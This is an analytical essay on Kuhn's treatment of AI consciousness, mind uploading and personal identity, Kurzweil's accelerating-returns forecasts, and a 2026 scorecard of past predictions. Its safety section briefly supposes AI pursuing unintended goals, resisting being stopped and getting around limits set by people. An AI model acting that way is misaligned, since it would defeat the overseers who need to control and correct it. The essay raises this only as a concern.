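But he goes too far when he rules out any conceivable scientific test. Behaviour can't settle the question, but researchers with a well-supported theory of human consciousness could look inside a machine and apply it. Patrick Butlin and colleagues tried something like this in 2023, using "indicator properties" drawn from several scientific theories. They concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious but that there were no obvious barriers to building one that could be. They assumed that the right computations are sufficient for consciousness, so Searle would not have accepted the result. Kurzweil had warned in 2006 that any consciousness detector would have philosophical assumptions built into it. He said Searle's detector would check for human neurotransmitters and Dennett's for self-reflection.

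Kuhn's own approach is to ask what follows from each possible cause of consciousness. In 2015 he listed five:

| Cause of consciousness | Could advanced AI be conscious? | Could a person be uploaded? |
|---|---|---|
| It is entirely physical (physicalism) | Almost certainly | Yes, eventually |
| It is an extra feature of physical reality, beyond the known particles and fields | Open question | Possibly |
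| It is a feature of every particle and field (panpsychism) | Likely | Probably |
| It requires a separate, nonphysical substance (dualism) | Seemingly impossible | Seemingly impossible |
| It is the ultimate reality, from which the physical world derives | Anything could be, or already is | Unclear whether it would make any difference |

Kuhn's verdict under physicalism is too quick. Searle thought the brain produces consciousness by physical means, but he denied that a computer could do it by running a program. If consciousness is physical, some artificial system could presumably have it, but that system may not resemble the AI people build. On his current website, Kuhn deals with this by removing any time limit. If consciousness requires a living body, he writes, engineers will build one. Seth, who thinks consciousness depends on life, considers conscious AI unlikely "along current trajectories".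 He and Kuhn can both be right, because Kuhn's verdict is about what is eventually possible.

The second row has a similar problem. Kuhn's example of an extra feature of reality is the "qualia space" of integrated information theory, in which each experience has its own shape. Tononi, who proposed the theory, expects a digital upload to be a zombie, so Kuhn's "possibly" can apply only to an upload into very different hardware.

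Even the dualists disagree more than the table suggests. The philosopher Richard Swinburne told Kuhn in 2016 that a law of nature might give a nonphysical mind to any computer that is complicated enough. His dualism therefore allows for conscious machines. But no such law could determine whose mind it would be, so people who want to be uploaded couldn't be sure the resulting mind would be theirs.

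*Virtual Immortality* (Kuhn, 2016) extended the list to nine causes, partly by splitting physicalism into several versions and adding quantum theories. *A Landscape of Consciousness* (Kuhn, 2024) is a survey of about 175,000 words in the journal *Progress in Biophysics and Molecular Biology*, in which Kuhn set out to collect and categorise theories without judging between them. The survey's Closer To Truth website now covers about 500 theories in 11 categories. This is useful as a map, but it doesn't show how likely conscious AI is, because Kuhn mostly declines to say how probable he finds each theory. He admits only to a hunch in favour of "something of a Dualism-Idealism mashup", idealism being the view in the last row of the table. The hunch doesn't settle much, because dualism is the row least favourable to conscious machines and idealism is among the most favourable.

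### Six claimants to be Robert Kuhn

Suppose that a digital copy of a brain would be conscious. Kuhn still doubts that anyone could survive by being copied. He imagines a perfect procedure that makes five replicas of him and leaves the original unharmed. All six now sincerely claim to be Robert Kuhn, and the original can't prove his priority. Kuhn asks what the original would notice, and sees four possible outcomes:

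1. He notices no difference. The replicas are like identical twins, separate people who begin to diverge from him at once.
2. His awareness spreads over all six bodies and merges into a single blurred picture.
3. His awareness jumps from one body to another, or breaks into fragments.
4. His awareness disappears, although all six still claim to be him.

Kuhn accepts the first. In 2015 he said that he might undergo the procedure, since it would not affect him "one whit", but that he wouldn't let anyone destroy the original. His current website says that the original has not achieved virtual immortality and has gained only "an enlarged family".

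A short argument supports him. If replicas A and B were both Kuhn, they would be the same person. They can't be, because they are in different places and having different experiences. Both are related to Kuhn in exactly the same way, so there is no reason to say that only one of them is Kuhn, and therefore neither is. Making only one replica doesn't obviously help, because it would be strange if whether that replica was Kuhn depended on whether someone made a second one.

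This is a problem for Kuhn's table. He says that if physicalism is true, a person could be uploaded and some kind of virtual immortality would be attainable. Yet in his copying example, he concludes that the original person doesn't survive even in a replica that works perfectly. The table covers whether an upload would be conscious, but not whether it would be the same person, which no theory of consciousness can answer by itself. The philosopher Susan Schneider objects to uploading on these grounds. She holds that a person has to exist continuously through space and time, so an upload would be "an unwitting imposter". The computer scientist Jason Resch agrees that a theory of identity is needed, but defends one in which people do survive.

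Kuhn has wavered on whether virtual immortality is possible. In 2016 he called it a pipe dream that would be "never possible" for his own inner awareness. On his website he now puts "perhaps" before "never possible in principle". He is uncomfortable with the suggestion that this view makes him a dualist. It doesn't have to, because a physicalist can also hold that a perfect copy of a person is somebody else.

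Kurzweil reached much the same view of copying in 2002, well before Kuhn published his example. The body constantly replaces its molecules, he reasoned, but a pattern lasts, like the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, so perhaps a person is a pattern. But a scanner could copy that pattern while he slept, and he "may not even know" that the copy existed. If someone then told him that his old body was no longer necessary, he would object. He concluded that the copy is not him, and that copying him and destroying the original would be the end of him.

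Kurzweil then took the argument further than Kuhn had. Replacing a brain bit by bit has the same result as copying it and destroying the original, so he reasoned that gradual replacement must also be the end of him. But nature is already replacing him gradually, and he left open whether he is therefore always turning into someone else. The University of Oregon's *Personal Identity* describes a later clip in which he still recommends thinking of ourselves as "patterns of information".

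The weak step is the claim that the two procedures are equivalent. Both end with the same machine, but gradual replacement never produces a second person, and Kurzweil exists continuously throughout. Someone who shares Schneider's view that continuity matters could refuse to be scanned and still accept new parts one at a time.

Philosophers disagree about whether the new parts would preserve experience. Chalmers thinks a person's experience would stay the same if silicon chips did exactly what the neurons had done. Searle thought experience might shrink as the chips went in, even though the patient's behavior stayed the same.

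## Forecasts of human-level AI and the singularity, and how Kuhn treated them

People alive today will have to choose between being scanned and being gradually replaced only if the technology arrives fairly soon, and Kurzweil thinks it will. He argues that information technology improves exponentially, and that most people expect too little because they assume progress will continue at its present speed.

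### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2002) explained the argument in *The Intelligent Universe*, at a meeting where Minsky also spoke. An evolutionary process uses each thing it produces to produce the next one more quickly. DNA took billions of years to appear, but the human species took only hundreds of thousands. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper. By 2002, they chose some high-level parameters, and computers worked out twelve levels of design below those.

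Kurzweil called this the law of accelerating returns. His best evidence is the growth in the amount of computing a dollar buys. He said it doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and in less than a year by 2002. If it doubled every ten months, a dollar would buy about a billion times as much computing after 25 years (30 doublings).

He also made a bolder claim, that the rate of fundamental innovation itself doubles every decade. A Nobel Prize-winning biologist had said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that it would take a hundred years at the 2002 rate of progress, but said that with acceleration it would take only 25. If the rate doubles every ten years, the progress made in *T* years, measured in years at the starting rate, is

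*P*(*T*) = (10 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(*T*/10) − 1)

This gives 67 years of progress after 25 years and reaches 100 only after 30. For the whole twenty-first century it gives about 15,000 years, where Kurzweil said 20,000. Counting each whole decade at the speed reached only at its end would produce his figures.

That slip matters much less than the assumption that innovation keeps speeding up. Without that acceleration, a century contains only a hundred years of progress. Kurzweil admitted that the rate of innovation is harder to measure. Anyone who plots it has to decide which inventions count, and it is easy to include more of the recent ones. The price of computing is much better evidence, but only about computers, not about progress in general.

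### Does more computing bring more intelligence?

Exponential trends can stop, but Kurzweil argued that growth in computing power had already continued through several changes of technology. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they switched to transistors, which were already used in radios. Integrated circuits were the fifth such technology, and he expected three-dimensional molecular computing to be the sixth. Past successes are a reason to expect another, but a replacement may not be ready in time. Computing has become cheaper more slowly than he expected, with the computing power a dollar buys doubling in nearer two years than one. AI companies have made up much of the difference by buying far more chips.

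A more serious objection is that faster computers don't write their own programs. Kurzweil replied that software was improving too, though more slowly, and that researchers could learn the rest by reverse engineering the brain. He thought this was manageable because the genome holds only about 800 million bytes, which he thought would compress to about 23 million, less than Microsoft Word. The genome doesn't need to list the brain's connections because it sets up a partly random network that then organises itself by learning. He called it "rather conservative" to expect a model of how the whole brain works within 25 years, or by 2027.

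The size of the genome is weaker evidence than it seems, because a short program can be very hard to find and the genome works only inside a living cell that can read it. Minsky objected to the whole approach in an interview with Kurzweil, which Danaylov (2014) recommends in *Kurzweil Interviews Minsky*. "You can't understand a computer by knowing how the transistors work," Minsky said. He thought researchers needed a theory of thinking before they could make sense of the brain's parts.

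Engineers eventually built capable AI without a model of the brain or a theory of thinking. But Kurzweil was right about an important part of the process. He said people would have to educate the new machine and could do it quickly because the Web would contain all accessible human knowledge, which is close to how companies train language models. More computing did bring more intelligence, because it let engineers train larger networks on more text.

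His comparison of total computing power was less successful. He estimated that all human brains together perform 10²⁶ calculations a second, or about 10¹⁶ per person, and expected machines to overtake that total in the 2020s. The best AI chips of 2026 do very roughly 10¹⁶ low-precision operations a second, so matching his estimate would take billions of them, far more than anyone has made. AI became useful in research long before machines could reach that total, which suggests that combined computing power was never a good measure of what they could do.

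### 2029, 2045 and 2073

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. The publisher's note to his book *The Singularity is Nearer* traces this forecast to his books of 1999 and 2005. He expects the singularity in 2045, and says in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil* that people will be able to multiply their intelligence "many millions fold" by then. Kurzweil may have given Kuhn these dates too, but Kuhn's essays mention neither, though they quote him at length on consciousness.

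Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, follows from his date for human-level AI, 2029, with little extra theory. Doubling every nine or ten months for sixteen years multiplies computing power about a millionfold. His singularity is therefore roughly a continuation of the old hardware trend, and doesn't need the sudden takeoff that others associate with the word. If machines as good as human researchers also speed up AI research, the singularity could come before 2045. If computing power keeps doubling every two years, the same growth would take until about 2069.

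Minsky's date for AI was 44 years later than Kurzweil's. When Kuhn asked him, apparently in 1999, for a grand prediction about the internet, Minsky answered that in a hundred years people would call it important "until the development of [true] artificial intelligence in 2073". Kuhn added the word "true". The exact year sounds at least half like a joke, since Minsky attributed it to imaginary people in the future, but he can hardly have expected human-level AI within 30 years.

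### Are we the first?

Kurzweil also used his theory to argue that we are probably alone, or at least ahead of everyone else. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he reasoned as follows:

1. A civilisation that invents computers needs only a few centuries to become vastly more intelligent and start spreading through space.
2. If there were many civilisations, some would have reached that stage millions of years ago.
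3. Their engineering would be on such a scale that we should be able to see it.
4. We see nothing of the kind, so there are probably no such civilisations.

The first step is again the law of accelerating returns, but the lack of any sign of other civilisations could equally be evidence against that law. There may be many civilisations that never spread, because their progress levels off or they lose interest.

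Another problem comes from Kurzweil's suggestion, included in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, that intelligence could expand at the speed of light. We would first see a civilisation expanding at that speed when it reached us. Even at 99% of light speed, one that set out from a million light years away would be visible for only about 10,000 years before it got here. An empty sky therefore shows that no civilisation has arrived, but it is much weaker evidence that none is on the way.

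The planetary scientist Bruce Murray reached the opposite conclusion during Kuhn's roundtable about the year 3000. According to the transcript, *Can We Imagine the Far Future* (2003), he could not imagine that among all the possible habitats in the universe there was "just one success". He predicted definitive evidence of alien intelligence within 50 years. Murray admitted this was intuition, and the argument is weak because a large number of habitats doesn't make alien intelligence likely if the chance of it in each is tiny. Kuhn later included Kurzweil in an episode on the far future with the physicists Freeman Dyson, Lawrence Krauss and Frank Tipler, but Closer To Truth's *What might intelligence become* lists the guests without giving their answers.

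### The panel on the year 2025

The forecasts from Kuhn's 2000 roundtable on the year 2025 are easier to check, because the date has passed and Kuhn's *Can We See the Near Future* (2003) includes a transcript.

Feigenbaum thought forecasting was easier than Kuhn made it sound. He said that what will be in use in 25 years can already be found in the research laboratories of major universities and corporations. He predicted search engines with enough knowledge of the real world to answer what a person is really asking, and programs that read the medical literature and extract what they learn. Both now exist, but he expected them to use large knowledge bases and his own expert systems, whereas language models do these jobs by learning from text. His rule was sound, since neural networks were also in the laboratories of 2000, but it gave him no way to tell which research would succeed.

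Bart Kosko, an electrical engineer, predicted that chips would be more powerful than the human brain in 25 or 30 years. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, as Kurzweil estimated, Kosko was about right. He also predicted that smart weapons would become so cheap that attacking would cost less than defending, which describes drone warfare quite well.

The panel did worse on politics and money. Feigenbaum expected the United Nations to have about 400 countries by 2025, but it has 193. The futurist Graham Molitor thought the stock market would double or triple, and Edward de Bono thought it would be dead, but American share prices roughly quadrupled.

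Nobody on the panel gave a date for human-level AI. Kuhn ended the programme with a hunch that there was a one in twenty chance of something "really unexpected" by 2025. That now looks far too low, since by then machines could hold a conversation on almost any subject, which none of his five forecasters had mentioned.

### What Kuhn asked the optimists

In these early panels Kuhn mostly challenged the forecasters' methods. He asked Molitor how he could be "presumptuous enough" to predict the next thousand years and whether he was ignoring discontinuities. Molitor replied that discontinuities only show that people "haven't done their homework". When Molitor forecast the weight of an average man in the year 3000, Kuhn asked whether he was just extrapolating. Kuhn's questions were good and apply equally well to Kurzweil's curves.

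Kuhn was less critical of uploading at the time. Kosko told the same panel that engineers would build a "Heaven" on a chip by transferring human consciousness into a computer, where people could create worlds by thinking. Kuhn explained the idea to viewers, and when another guest said people might not want to edit their memories, he defended it as giving people options. He did not ask Kosko whether the copy would be conscious or the same person.

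By 2015, Kuhn was complaining that techno-futurists argue only about when the singularity and virtual immortality will arrive, with estimates from 10 to 100 years, and never about whether they can. He called himself a skeptic because he challenged the philosophical assumptions, "not because I doubt the science". He set the optimists' claims beside those of Searle, Chalmers and Tononi, and he thought uploading might take hundreds or thousands of years even if consciousness is entirely physical.

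A year later, in the 2016 essay on Closer To Truth's website, he doubted the science too, writing that its complexity is "vastly underrated". He listed about 85 billion neurons, up to 1,000 trillion synapses and ten billion proteins in each neuron, and asked how a scanner could read all this in enough detail without damaging the brain. He now thought uploading "virtually impossible for centuries, if not millennia". He still thought complexity would only delay uploading, though, while consciousness might rule it out altogether.

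These are reasons to doubt uploading, but they have little to do with human-level machine intelligence. Engineers would need the details of Kuhn's own brain to upload him, but they don't need any particular person's brain to build a machine that does intellectual work, and the companies that build language models have not scanned any. Kuhn ends the 2016 essay by saying that both virtual immortality and the singularity must confront "the deep cause of consciousness", but this is true only of virtual immortality.

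Kuhn did ask whether some kinds of thinking require consciousness, which would matter to the forecast because an AI without inner awareness would then be less powerful. There is now some evidence on this. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, so either some of them are conscious or research mathematics doesn't require consciousness. Any kind of thinking that does require it must be one these systems still do badly.

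Kuhn focused on whether the machines would be conscious, so he largely stopped asking whether the forecasts were any good. Other interviewers pressed Kurzweil on this. In StarTalk's *Gazing into the Future with Ray Kurzweil*, the professor Gary Marcus played devil's advocate and pointed out that Kurzweil's predictions often disagree with mainstream projections. That is a fair reason to ask for evidence, although mainstream forecasts of human-level AI have since moved a long way towards Kurzweil's.

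### Safety and control

In 2000, Kuhn asked Feigenbaum what AI would be doing "for us, or to us", which gave Feigenbaum a chance to talk about danger. He talked about sorting out information clutter, and the danger he mentioned was biological warfare. Kosko worried that people would use greater computing power to rule one another, perhaps through a single world government.

According to Kuhn's tribute, Minsky thought in 1999 that instant opinion polls were dangerous for democracy, and he wanted three or four colonies away from Earth as "life insurance". But the remarks Kuhn quotes include nothing about losing control of an AI. Kurzweil's joke that conscious machines would get mad at him is about the closest the older interviews come to that concern.

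This is a serious gap, particularly in conversations with people who expected machines to become far more intelligent than their makers. Kuhn's interest in consciousness did not help close it, because a machine that feels nothing can still pursue a goal its makers didn't intend and be just as hard to stop.

More recently, Closer To Truth has taken up the subject in two conversations of about ten minutes each with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, *Is AI Control Impossible?* and *Is AI Unexplainable in Principle?*. In the second, he argues that people may never be able to get full explanations of an AI's decisions. If he is right, it will be harder to check a system before trusting it, but it doesn't follow that control is impossible. People already limit what doctors and pilots may do without being able to explain every decision those professionals make. However, an AI may be much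 better than a doctor or pilot at getting around such limits.

### The forecasts in December 2026

Kurzweil has not changed the date of his forecast. In a talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, a web page of updates from 2022 to 2025, he says that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "will be here by 2029". AGI usually means much the same as human-level machine intelligence.

His date is no longer unusual. The Free Press Journal (October 2026), in *"It's Soon"*, reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI within two to three years, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a less demanding standard, "minimal AGI", and puts the chance of reaching it before 2028 at 65% (Digg, November 2026, *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*). These opinions are not independent, since both men have an interest in DeepMind's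 success, but both also know what unreleased models can do.

Whether the 2029 forecast proves right may depend on what counts as human-level. Leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. They are less reliable at ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. None met the standard it expects of employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

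Even if Kurzweil's date is right, it would only modestly support his theory. He expected cheaper computing than engineers achieved and a model of the brain that nobody has built. Heavy spending and a different method made up for these shortfalls. He deserves credit for seeing in 1999 that human-level AI could be 30 years away, when Minsky was talking about 2073.

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
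|---|---|---|
| Feigenbaum: search engines that understand what people are asking | 2025 | Right, but through language models |
| Feigenbaum: programs that learn from the medical literature | 2025 | Right, but not through expert systems |
| Kosko: chips more powerful than a brain | 2025–30 | About right, on Kurzweil's estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil: more computing in machines than in all human brains | 2020s | Far off |
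| Kurzweil: a model of how the whole brain works | 2027 | Far off |
| Kurzweil: self-replicating nanotechnology | 2027 | Far off |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI | 2029 | Plausible |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2045 | Open |
| Minsky: true AI | 2073 | Probably decades too late |
| Kuhn: no uploading for centuries, if ever | None | Open; nobody has uploaded a person |
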